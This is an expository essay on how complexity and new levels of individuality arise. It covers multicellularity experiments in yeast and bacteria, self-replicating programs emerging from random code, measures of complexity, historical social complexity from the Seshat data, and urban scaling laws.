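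Only the yeast that could not use oxygen became visible to the naked eye. Its average cluster radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to about 450,000. In the populations that used oxygen, the radius less than doubled. Oxygen lets cells get more energy from their food, but scarce oxygen does not reach far into a cluster, so being large is a disadvantage for yeast that uses it. Mills and colleagues consider oxygen a condition for complex life, but a small amount of it can evidently limit size.

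The clusters grew larger because their cells lengthened, from almost round to nearly three times as long as wide. At first, longer cells packed more loosely, which reduced the pressure that breaks clusters apart. Later, the branches became so entangled that a cluster held together even after many of the links between its cells had broken. The clusters became over 10,000 times tougher, going from weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood. Cell shape changed gradually, but cluster size rose sharply once the cells were about 2.5 times as long as wide, much as the largest connected group in a random network grows suddenly once there are enough links. Bozdag and colleagues reproduced the jump by deleting three more genes that affect cell shape and the links between cells.

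Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, continued the experiment to 1,000 rounds and found that selection on clusters had also changed the genome inside each cell. They studied the ten populations that could live without oxygen. In all ten, yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two had become dominant by day 50 and was still present on day 1,000. This was unexpected because yeast with a doubled genome usually loses the extra chromosomes within a few hundred generations.

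A doubled genome produces larger, longer cells, and therefore larger clusters. When Tong and colleagues artificially doubled the genome of yeast and let the yeast compete under selection for settling, the share with doubled genomes rose from 53% to 82% in three days. They then grew the evolved yeast for 70 days on a solid surface, where small groups do better. The genome shrank in 22 of 40 populations, returning to roughly its original size in nine of them. Doubling also made it easier for the yeast to gain or lose single chromosomes, which seems to have helped the largest clusters evolve. In 24 of 25 cases where a strain spontaneously lost its large size, its chromosome numbers had also changed.

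### Bacteria that used their cheats as seeds

The cells in a snowflake yeast cluster are nearly identical, so there is little conflict between them. There is much more in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In still broth, mutants that overproduce a glue stay attached after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Making the glue takes resources, so new mutants that make none soon spread through the mat. Biologists call them cheats because they benefit from the mat without helping to hold it up. The mat collapses once there are enough of them.

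In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tried using cheats as a group's means of reproduction, although most accounts treat them as something the group must suppress. A mat had to stay intact for six days and produce some cheats in that time. The researchers then transferred only the cheats to fresh broth for three days, during which some had to mutate back into glue-makers. A single colony of glue-makers, grown from one cell, founded the next mat. A line that failed at any stage died out.

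In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced cheats in time. For the main experiment, the researchers arranged 120 lines in 15 populations of eight. When a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it, so successful lines could multiply. Each population had about five replacements per generation.

After ten generations, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells. The evolved lines also switched between glue-makers and cheats earlier and more reliably. In the most successful line, a mutation had disrupted a gene called mutS. This disruption made copying errors more common in a run of seven identical DNA letters inside a gene that controls glue production. An extra letter stopped production, and its removal restarted it. When the researchers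 restored mutS, the line switched much less readily. This mechanism arose in only one line but spread to all eight places in its population.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues also ran a regime that removed the cheats, in which a glue-maker founded each new mat directly. This time no switch evolved, and the success of the groups remained linked to the success of their cells. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the stage between mats. Selection then favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the groups. Preventing this required keeping the lines separate between mats, as well as keeping the mats themselves separate.

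The 2014 paper calls its main result "fitness decoupling", meaning that the success of the cells no longer explains the success of the group. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the 2014 paper, treats decoupling as a metaphor with limits. One problem is that the count of cells stops after six days, while the count of new mats includes the next generation. Mats consist of cells, so in the long run the cells of a successful line also leave more descendants. It is safer to say that the cells grew less within each mat and that their lines survived more often as a result.

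### Selection within groups and between groups

The Pseudomonas experiment is a case of multilevel selection. Cheats gain on glue-makers inside every mat, while mats that complete the life cycle replace those that do not. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects. Let z be the share of cooperators in a group and w the average number of offspring per member. A bar marks the average over the whole population, and Δ marks the change from one generation to the next. Then

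w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection between groups. It is positive when groups with more cooperators produce more offspring per member. The second term is the average change within groups, weighted by how many offspring each group produces. It is negative when cheats always do better than the cooperators around them.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 cells, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B, and the rest are cheats. A cheat has 2 + 5z offspring, where z is the fraction of cooperators in its group, so every cell benefits from having cooperators nearby. Cooperating reduces a cell's own offspring by one, so a cooperator has 1 + 5z.

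| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring per cheat | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators a generation later | 400 of 520 (77%) | 40 of 280 (14%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because group A produces almost twice as many offspring as group B. In Price's equation, the covariance is 0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16. Their sum, 0.20, divided by the average of four offspring per cell, gives a rise of 0.05, from 50% to 55%.

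The gain does not last by itself. If all the offspring mixed and formed two new groups with 55% cooperators in each, the groups would no longer differ and the covariance would be zero. The share of cooperators would then fall to 49% in the next generation. If instead a single cell founded each new group, and 55% of the founders were cooperators, every group would consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheats, so no cheat could gain at a cooperator's expense. With groups of equal size, the share of cooperators would rise to 79% in one generation.

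Price's equation is an accounting identity that holds for any groups, including crowds of people. It does not explain why groups differ, and a positive covariance does not make a group an individual. In the example, a group succeeds by producing many cells, but to be an individual it must produce new groups that resemble it. Bozdag and colleagues argue that their yeast meets this standard, because whole clusters reproduce and have evolved traits, such as toughness, that no single cell can have.

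### A life cycle supplied from outside

Natural selection requires variation, reproduction and inheritance, but these are themselves products of evolution, so how the first groups could have had them is a puzzle. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes one solution, called scaffolding, in which the environment supplies all three before the groups can produce them on their own.

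The standard example is a hypothetical pond where bacterial mats form around reed stems. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat collapses, cells from another can drift over and settle on the empty stem. Mats that last longer or release more settlers will end up on more reeds, even though no mat has any mechanism for reproducing.

In the Pseudomonas experiment, the researchers played the role of the reeds and the water. They kept the mats in separate tubes, decided when each mat's life ended and transferred the cells. Snowflake yeast needed less help. Its clusters break up on their own, and the researchers mainly selected for large size.

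The switch in the best Pseudomonas line suggests how a group's own machinery could begin to control its life cycle. The change between mat and loose cells had depended on whatever mutations happened to occur, but it became fast and fairly predictable. The researchers still had to move the cells from tube to tube, so the line had acquired only part of a life cycle.

In a harder test, Ratcliff and colleagues removed the scaffold by growing snowflake yeast for 35 transfers without selecting for settling. No single-celled strain took over. The doubled genome was less durable and often shrank once small groups had the advantage. Some features of a group can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, while others depend on those conditions. This matters beyond microbes because Rainey, a co-author of the Pseudomonas study, also applies the idea of scaffolding to humans and AI.

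### What keeps the parts from competing

Snowflake yeast's branching shape prevents most conflict between its cells. All the cells in a branch descend from the cell at its base, so a branch that breaks off forms a cluster almost as genetically uniform as one founded by a single cell. A mutant therefore soon ends up in a cluster of its own kind, where it can no longer exploit others. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that the yeast needs no special defence against cheats. Animals get a similar benefit by starting life as a fertilised egg.

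Groups can improve without this protection, at least in simple ways. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflakes with yeast whose cells separate and later clump together. Over 24 weeks of selection, the clumping yeast increased its settling speed 12-fold and the snowflakes only 1.3-fold. But the clumps form while the yeast is settling and have no obvious parent clump to inherit from, so settling faster did not make them better candidates for being individuals.

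The first multicellular bodies were small clones, so their cells had no conflict to resolve. Bourke adds that these bodies benefited from controls their ancestors had already evolved on genes that copy themselves around the genome, genes that get into more than their share of sperm and eggs, and mitochondria that compete inside a cell. As bodies grew, each extra cell division was another chance for a harmful mutation, so controls on cells became more important.

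Cancer occurs when those controls fail. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, describe the view that a tumour grows by natural selection among the body's own cells, with mutants that divide faster displacing the rest. This corresponds to the within-group term in Price's equation. Selection among bodies has favoured defences against cancer, such as limits on cell division and signals that keep cells in place. They work well enough that a human body, with its trillions of cells, develops cancer less than once in a lifetime on average. Unlike a *Pseudomonas* cheat, which can outlive its mat and found another, a cancer cell almost always dies with the body.

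Bertolaso and Dieli do not think this is the whole explanation. Researchers have struggled to show that selection favours the early mutants, and some stages of cancer have little to do with new mutations. For example, tumour cells can spread by reactivating a programme that embryonic cells use to migrate. Whether a cell becomes cancerous also depends on the tissue around it, and the change may be reversible. If so, a body stays together partly by removing cheats and partly because its cells keep sending one another the right signals.

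The same logic applies one level up, in insect colonies. The queen corresponds to the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and the workers to the rest of the body. Bourke believes that worker policing, besides limiting conflict, helped queens and workers evolve into very different forms. Conflict is also limited because workers can't tell full sisters from half-sisters. If a queen has mated with several males, each worker would gain by raising her full sisters as new queens in preference to her half-sisters, but she can't identify them.

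Bourke also discusses a rival account by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who thinks that resolving conflict played very little part in starting these transitions. In his view, a new organism arises only from a closed group, one that takes in no new genes after a pair founds it and whose helpers commit to helping for life. Societies whose members can leave and find mates elsewhere follow a separate path and do not turn into organisms, however elaborate they become. Bourke accepts that closure and lifelong commitment are critical, but objects that Boomsma does not fully explain how they evolve. If Boomsma is right, a human society would be a poor starting point for a new individual, because people can leave it and have children elsewhere.

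### What has not evolved in the test tube

Neither experiment has produced anything like an animal's body. Bozdag and colleagues call their yeast "undifferentiated", and its cells have the same size and shape inside the cluster and at its edge. The dying cells perform a special task, but they use a process that single-celled yeast already had. The Pseudomonas bacteria also had both of their forms from the start, and they switch between them by changing their DNA. An animal makes nerve, muscle and skin from the same DNA by turning genes on and off in the right cells at the right time, and no programme for doing this has evolved in either experiment.

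This may be only a matter of time, since a thousand days is very short. Ratcliff and colleagues note that the known transitions to complex multicellular life, with clearly distinct cell types, took millions of years. But most lineages in nature seem to stop early. Of the 25 or more that became multicellular, Bozdag and colleagues count only five that evolved complex bodies: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae.

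The experiments make it very unlikely that the first move from single cells to groups was a hard step, because it happens within weeks when large size is an advantage. They do not settle whether the origin of animals, one of the most popular candidates, was one, because animals required much more than cells that stay together. The clusters have become better at sinking and at not breaking, but nothing suggests that they process information better than their individual cells.

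## Self-replicating programs from random code: does complexity rise by itself?

The yeast and bacteria in those experiments could already reproduce, and the researchers decided which groups survived. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used neither existing replicators nor selection by researchers. They filled a computer's memory with random programs, let the programs overwrite one another, and checked whether any started copying themselves.

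The experiment uses a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255. Ten of these 256 values are commands and the computer skips the rest, so a random program contains only two or three commands on average and usually does nothing. In each round, the computer joins programs end to end in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, then cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. Commands and data share the same memory, so a running program can change itself or its partner. There is no fitness function, so nothing scores or rewards the programs.

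In 40% of 1,000 runs, the soup changed abruptly within 16,000 rounds, as copies of one program and its variants took over. The researchers detected this with a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − C

H is the information per byte, in bits, calculated only from how often each byte value occurs. C is the number of bits per byte that a compressor needs to store the whole soup. In a random soup, both are about 8, so the difference is about zero. If every byte were the same, both would be zero. But if the soup consisted of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, H would be 6 and C would be close to zero, because the compressor could store the program once and record that it repeats.

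Replicators also appeared in control runs without random changes to bytes, so those changes are not needed. The choice of language matters. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single command, the researchers could write a replicator by hand, but they never saw one arise.

### How copying starts

A loop of five commands is enough to copy a program. The computer tracks two positions on the tape, a read head and a write head, which both start at the first byte. In an example with programs shortened to nine bytes, the first program in a pair is `[{.>]>.{[` and the second can be anything. Together they form an 18-byte tape, and a head that moves off one end reappears at the other.

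| Command | First time through the loop | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| `[` starts the loop | Byte 1 is not zero, so the loop begins | Byte 2 is not zero, so it continues |
| `{` moves the write head back | From byte 1 round to byte 18 | To byte 17 |
| `.` copies from the read head to the write head | Byte 1 goes into byte 18 | Byte 2 goes into byte 17 |
| `>` moves the read head on | To byte 2 | To byte 3 |
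| `]` ends the loop | Byte 2 is not zero, so back to `[` | Byte 3 is not zero, so back to `[` |

After nine passes through the loop, the first program has overwritten the second with its own bytes in reverse order. The first program's bytes read the same in both directions, so the reversed copy is identical to the original and will overwrite its next partner in the same way.

Most programs with this loop are not symmetrical. Their copies come out backwards, and a backwards loop stops when it reaches a `]` with no `[` before it. The copy still replaces the partner's mostly meaningless bytes with a string containing several commands, which later pairings can build on. Imperfect copying can therefore begin well before any program copies itself reliably.

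### Merging as the source of complexity

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led the research, interprets the results in Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024). In his account, only code can write code, so short fragments that happen to produce more code become more common. The amount of computation in the soup therefore rises steadily before self-replicating programs take over. The takeover follows quickly once several fragments combine into one that copies a whole program. The resulting programs are often far more elaborate than copying requires, with nested loops and thousands of steps in each interaction.

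He compares this to the merger that produced the first complex cells, and considers such merging a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. As evidence, he points out that the same complexity appears with mutation switched off, even though the initial random bytes are far too few to contain more than a few consecutive characters of working code. He sees the partnership of people and technology as the latest major transition, and has since extended the idea to societies of AI models.

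The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli had a similar idea in 1953, when he ran some of the first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer in Princeton. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe his rules and rebuild his system in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. The system is a row of 512 cells containing numbers. Each number's value sets how many cells away it copies itself, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If that cell already held a number, the value found there sets the position of another copy, also counted from the starting point. For example, a 4 that lands on a −3 copies itself four cells to the right of its starting point and also three to the left. One number's presence can therefore help another multiply. When two numbers arrive in the same empty cell, another rule either deletes them or replaces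 them with a new number, which serves as a mutation.

The numbers soon formed groups that could spread only as a whole. Barricelli called these groups symbioorganisms and reported that they could repair damage and that some became parasites. He concluded that starting evolution required lasting associations between separate replicators, as well as reproduction and mutation.

Ashford and colleagues also saw repeating patterns that spread, both in Barricelli's original row and on a two-dimensional grid, which he had proposed but apparently never tried. They tested rules modelled on DNA in two versions. In the first, strands could only get longer, while in the second they could also pair up, merge where they overlapped and split. Across 50 runs of each, repeated sequences of six to eight letters became common in many runs of the second version but rarely in the first. The first version also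 had no way to copy a strand, so the difference may come from copying alone, which makes this weaker evidence for merging than it seems.

The most direct test comes from Agüera y Arcas's own team. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that identifies a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it never takes over. The detector runs a program against random partners for five generations, on nine or ten separate lines, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive in their original positions. They could then compare pairing programs with simply generating them at random.

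| How the programs arose | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Pairing, as in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that pairing produces just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands or the number 64 | 94,000 |

(The number 64 helps because it can place one head exactly at the start of the partner.)

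Pairing is about six times faster than blind chance, but much of its benefit seems to come from filling the soup with commands. Random bytes in the same proportions do better, even though the programs never interact. The last two rows are a less fair comparison because people who knew the language chose those proportions. Generating a whole new program each time also changes far more bytes than pairing does, but when Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at a time, the last method still needed only 1.9 million programs.

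Knierim and colleagues also prevented merging by cancelling any interaction in which a program copied a string assembled from too many earlier strings. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. So in this system merging helps a replicator to spread but is not needed to produce the first one. Agüera y Arcas also reports mergers after the takeover, which this experiment did not cover. Knierim and colleagues still believe that living things make powerful use of recombination, but they no longer regard the pairing of programs as a good model of it.

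### Why digital evolution stalls

A takeover is only the beginning of evolution, and earlier digital worlds have rarely gone much further. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He wrote the first replicator by hand and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. They soon evolved parasites, which used other programs' code to copy themselves. But Standish (2002) writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and its successor Avida "ultimately peter out". He measured the complexity of the programs in a Tierra run and found no increase. In Barricelli's larger experiments, one simple symbioorganism also took over, and the whole row settled into a repeating cycle, which he called "organized homogeneity".

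Researchers have proposed several explanations. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, notes that Tierra and Avida stop programs from writing into one another's memory, which protects them from destruction but also limits how they can interact. The random soup has no such protection, but its programs cannot grow beyond 64 bytes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that replicating programs mostly copy a description of themselves, while the computer does the construction. A bacterium has to build its own machinery for reading genes, so that machinery can evolve, whereas the meaning of each command in the soup never changes.

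Adding variety helps prevent the stall. Barricelli claimed he could do this by applying different rules in different parts of the row, or by running several worlds that occasionally exchanged segments. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues reached a similar result with modern computers in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). They divided about 524,000 random programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a formula to calculate, such as a quadratic or cubic. A program that got the right answer could always interact with another, while one that failed could do so only 30% of the time. The computer never did the copying, so programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

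Self-replication can reduce what a population is able to do. The first replicators to spread needed all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of formulas that the population could calculate fell as they took over. It recovered only when a type evolved that copied itself with a few bytes and left room for other code. Populations that worked on one hard formula in isolation consistently failed to make progress, even when the researchers rewarded partial success. They succeeded when 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, so that solutions to easy formulas could spread and become starting points for harder ones.

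Connection clearly helped here, but people had designed the set of tasks, which ended at 32. Avida also relies on tasks supplied from outside, which *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticises as a device to keep evolution from stagnating. No digital world has yet shown that replicators, left to themselves, will keep producing new kinds of complexity.

### A rising maximum without any drive

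The history of life seems to show an increase in complexity that these simulations do not, since the first organisms were simple cells and some of today's have brains. But the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this increase does not require a drive towards greater complexity. He reasoned, as Okasha does about nested levels, that life began close to the lowest possible complexity, so even random change would raise the maximum. Most organisms would remain simple, and bacteria are still the most common form of life.

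To see how strong the effect is, suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum complexity and each moves one unit up or down at random in every period, never going below the minimum. After 100 periods, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex one is more than 30 above it. After 10,000 periods, the average is about 80 and the maximum more than 300, but values near the minimum are still the most common. Someone who tracked only the most complex lineage at each point would see steady progress, even though no lineage above the minimum was ever more likely to rise than to fall.

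The biologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases really are more likely than decreases. In 1994 he described three ways to tell them apart:

- **The minimum.** In a driven trend, the simplest members usually become more complex too. In a passive one, they stay where they are.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** If the trend is driven, descendants will be more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler.
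- **Subgroups far from the minimum.** A passive trend produces a lopsided spread because the lower limit blocks movement in one direction. A subgroup that arose far above the limit should spread evenly both ways, unless something is also pushing it upwards.

The continued success of bacteria suggests that life as a whole has followed a passive trend, and McShea found no general tendency towards greater complexity when he compared the backbones of several groups of mammals with those of their ancestors. In some other groups, though, complexity seems to have tended to rise. W. Bruce Saunders and colleagues found in 1999 that the seams inside the coiled shells of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, became more complicated more often than they became simpler. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that many separate lineages of crustaceans had evolved more specialised limbs.

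These tests apply only to the kind of complexity being measured. Limbs may become more varied while the number of cell types stays the same. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have argued that, unless selection or some constraint prevents it, parts tend to become more different from one another because changes accumulate in each part separately. This tendency is a sort of drive toward complexity, but the differences it produces need not be useful.

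### Functional information

Wong, Hazen and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose a law that covers minerals and stars as well as life. It holds that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. For atoms and minerals, the relevant function may simply be to last. The definition goes back to earlier work by Hazen and the biologist Jack Szostak:

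I = −log₂ F

F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as a chosen standard. I is 1 bit if half of them do, and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does.

The random programs make a good example. Knierim and colleagues found one replicator in about 29 million programs when all byte values were equally likely. Self-replication at their standard therefore has

I = −log₂(1 / 29,000,000) ≈ 24.8 bits

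If the possible configurations are instead programs drawn from their best mixture of bytes, one in 94,000 is a replicator and I falls to about 16.5 bits. The same function seems less remarkable because the set of alternatives has changed. For a living cell, nobody can list the alternatives or test what fraction would work, so calculating I is impossible in practice.

The choice of function matters just as much. Fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes, so their functional information for sight falls, but they also save energy and may gain functional information for surviving in the dark. Wong, Hazen and colleagues accept that function depends on context, and consider this a strength because usefulness in nature does too. But this dependence also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can respond to almost any loss by naming another function that has improved.

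Functional information also does not measure structure. A lock that opens for one of 33 million combinations has 25 bits of functional information, about as much as the replicator, although the combination is only a string of digits.

The law does not conflict with Gould's argument, since lineages that change at random are not under selection for anything. Cicala and colleagues' isolated populations are harder to reconcile with the law, because they contained thousands of different programs and underwent selection for a function but made no progress on hard formulas. The law gives no rate, so one can always say that the increase would have come later. But if selection can fail for that long in a simple computer world, the law is of little use for predicting when, or whether, anything new will appear.

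### Energy flow per gram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a measure that is much easier to calculate, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. In *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), he ranked systems by this measure and found that those that appeared later in the universe's history tend to have higher values. The table gives his approximate figures, converted to watts per kilogram.

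| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| The Earth's air and surface water | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Animals | 2 |
| The human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

Chaisson argues that anything ordered needs a flow of energy to build and maintain it, so a more complex system should need a larger flow for its size. But measuring complexity by energy flow relative to size doesn't account for what the energy does. A candle flame has a far higher value than any society. If a computer chip is redesigned to do the same calculations on half the power, its value halves, although the new design is probably better.

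Small organisms are also a problem for this trend. By Lane's figures, the average bacterium uses 190 watts per kilogram, nearly a hundred times the value for animals and almost four times that for modern society. Single-celled eukaryotes, which have nuclei and mitochondria, use only 60 watts per kilogram. Chaisson treats exceptions as scatter around a general trend and prefers typical values to peaks, which is reasonable, since growing microbes use energy much faster than dormant ones. But bacteria are among the oldest and most common living things, so they are an awkward exception to a trend that is supposed to run from early, simple things to late, complex ones.

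Gould's point also applies to the whole table. Each row lists something newer with a higher value than the row before, but the values for the stars, plants and animals in earlier rows have not risen to match. Because the table lists only record holders, its values would rise from row to row whether or not anything was pushing the rest upward.

The last row depends heavily on what counts as part of society. Chaisson divides the energy that people use, about 18 trillion watts, by the weight of their bodies alone. Most of that energy goes through engines, buildings and machines. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that weight instead gives about 0.016 watts per kilogram, which would put modern society below plants.

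## Human societies and cities: what size and connection changed

Historians and archaeologists measure how a society is organised by features such as how many people live under one government, how many ranks of official it has and whether it keeps written records. These measures are more direct than energy use per kilogram, which is a poor measure of organisation. Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, and his colleagues have collected such measures in a databank called Seshat, which covers societies from early farming villages to the empires of the nineteenth century.

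### One scale for 414 societies

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, compared 414 societies from 30 regions. They chose three regions in each of ten parts of the world, one where centralised government appeared early, one late and one in between, and sampled each region at hundred-year intervals. They coded 51 variables for each society and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money.

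They then used principal component analysis, which finds the line through a cloud of data points along which the points differ most. This line accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the nine characteristics were unrelated. Every characteristic tended to rise with every other, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88.

The relationships also held across continents. Turchin and colleagues left out one part of the world, worked out the relationships from the rest and used them to predict the values for the societies left out. The predictions were much more accurate than guessing the average each time. On a scale where 0 matches that guess and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 for population and 0.53 for money. They were best for North America and close to useless for Southeast Asia, which had only eight cases.

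So large societies on different continents, some with no contact, tended to develop similar features, such as officials, roads, records and money. But the researchers had chosen characteristics that would be expected to increase together, which makes a single dimension less surprising. They acknowledge that the nine characteristics don't cover other kinds of complexity, such as the intricate marriage rules of some Aboriginal Australian groups.

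Complexity mostly rose over time, although steep declines were common. Turchin and colleagues think something was pushing it upwards, which would make the rise a driven trend in McShea's sense. They suggest the cause was competition between societies, especially war. In many regions, complexity stayed flat for centuries and then jumped.

### Size first, then writing, then size again

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same 414 entries, which by their count describe 285 societies, some in several centuries. They accepted the first dimension but argued that it hides the order in which things happened. To illustrate this, they took points from a perfect wave and showed that a single straight line captured 98% of the variation without revealing the wave.

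They therefore added the second dimension, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. A society scores high on it if it has a lot of writing, money and texts for its size, and low if it is large but keeps few records. As the main complexity score rises, the second score falls until the main score reaches about −2.5, rises until it reaches about −0.5, and then falls again (the average society has a main score of zero). On average, societies first grew mainly in size, then mainly in their ability to handle information, and then in size again. Shin and colleagues call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold.

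Upper Egypt in about 3600 BC and Iceland in about AD 1000 were both near the first threshold. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second between AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a palace, a treasury, a Chinese-style script and a formal law code, and its dominant clan had extended its territory.

The pattern may arise because the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the population. A band of 30 people has 435 possible pairs, and a town of 3,000 has about 4.5 million. Nobody can remember who owes what to whom in such a town, so further growth depends on ledgers, laws and officials. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies that collapsed without any obvious outside cause did so because their records and institutions had not kept up with their size, but they don't have enough data to test this.

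Societies in the Americas mostly stayed below the first threshold. Only the Inca region around Cuzco passed the second, and it kept records on knotted cords. Shin and colleagues think the lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads kept most American societies too small to need writing. This is the weakest part of the analysis because the sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan.

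The thresholds are bends in an average, not sizes at which a society suddenly changes state. The researchers found them largely by inspecting graphs and describe them as porous. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) does report two clearly separate clusters in a version of the Seshat data. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters, but concluded that they were probably an artefact of Seshat beginning to follow different regions at different times and levels of complexity.

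### The dispute over the data

About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points in the 2018 study are missing. Turchin and colleagues filled each gap several times with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, then repeated the analysis on each version. Nicholas Tosh and two colleagues objected that this produced some odd cases and that the measures should have included population density. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered that the odd cases were few and that the result held however they treated the gaps. On density, they pointed out that a small, simple society can be very dense if it has rich food sources.

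Most of the later criticism concerns a different Seshat paper, from 2019, which claimed that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become very large. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues found in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 61% of the data on such gods were unknown and that the analysis had counted every unknown as an absence. When they corrected this, the result reversed. The Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021 but has since defended the conclusion with a new analysis. The 2018 study did not treat unknowns this way.

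Other complaints are harder to dismiss. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), Edward Slingerland and his co-authors criticised the team's coding and its failure to make clear how involved expert historians were. Research assistants without training in the relevant period did most of the coding, and they often copied a value from one century to the next. For one region of China, 110 entries on religion and ritual came from 16 separate observations. Slingerland and his co-authors also objected that the 2018 paper claimed expert checks on all its data, but its supplement promised them only "when possible" or "when necessary".

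Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues responded to these criticisms in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2020). In *They call it coding errors*, Turchin argued that the critics' own database has a similar fault, because it records a single "yes" about Chinese religion for a span of 900 years, part of which left no relevant records. He added that Seshat's codes remain open to correction.

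These problems probably weaken the claims about religion more than the finding of a single dimension. Walls and roads leave better evidence than beliefs do, and random coding errors would usually weaken the correlations between characteristics rather than create them. The sudden jumps are less secure, because if coders carried a value forward until a source mentioned a change, a gradual development would look like a long plateau followed by a leap.

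### What doubling a city does

Modern cities allow a more exact comparison between a larger whole and its smaller counterparts. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues fitted many urban statistics to one formula:

Y = Y₀ × N^β

In the equation Y = Y₀N^β, Y is the quantity of interest, N is the population and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, the quantity grows in proportion to population. For wages, patents and similar outputs, β is often estimated at about 1.15. Doubling the population then multiplies output by 2^1.15, or about 2.22, which is about 11% more per person. One city of two million should therefore produce about 11% more than two separate cities of one million each. Individual estimates, mostly from the United States and Germany, vary considerably.

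| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the population | Change per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | × 2.41 | +21% |
| Serious crime | 1.16 | × 2.23 | +12% |
| Total wages | 1.12 | × 2.17 | +9% |
| Household electricity | 1.00 | × 2.00 | 0 |
| Road surface | 0.83 | × 1.78 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | × 1.71 | −15% |

Bettencourt offered an explanation in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (2013). He assumed that a city's output comes from encounters between people. If N people share an area A, each meets others at a rate proportional to the density, N/A. Crossing the city costs an amount proportional to its width, A^(1/2). The city can spread until the gains from encounters only just cover this cost:

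N/A ∝ A^(1/2), so A ∝ N^(2/3)

In a built-up city, people meet and travel along a network of streets. The typical gap between neighbours is (A/N)^(1/2), and the network needs about that much street for each person:

street area ∝ N × (A/N)^(1/2) ∝ N^(5/6)

Each person's encounters now depend on how many people share the streets, so

total output ∝ N × N / N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

The predicted exponents are therefore 1.17 for output and 0.83 for infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to crime and infectious disease, because they also spread through encounters, which grow faster than the population whether or not anybody benefits from them.

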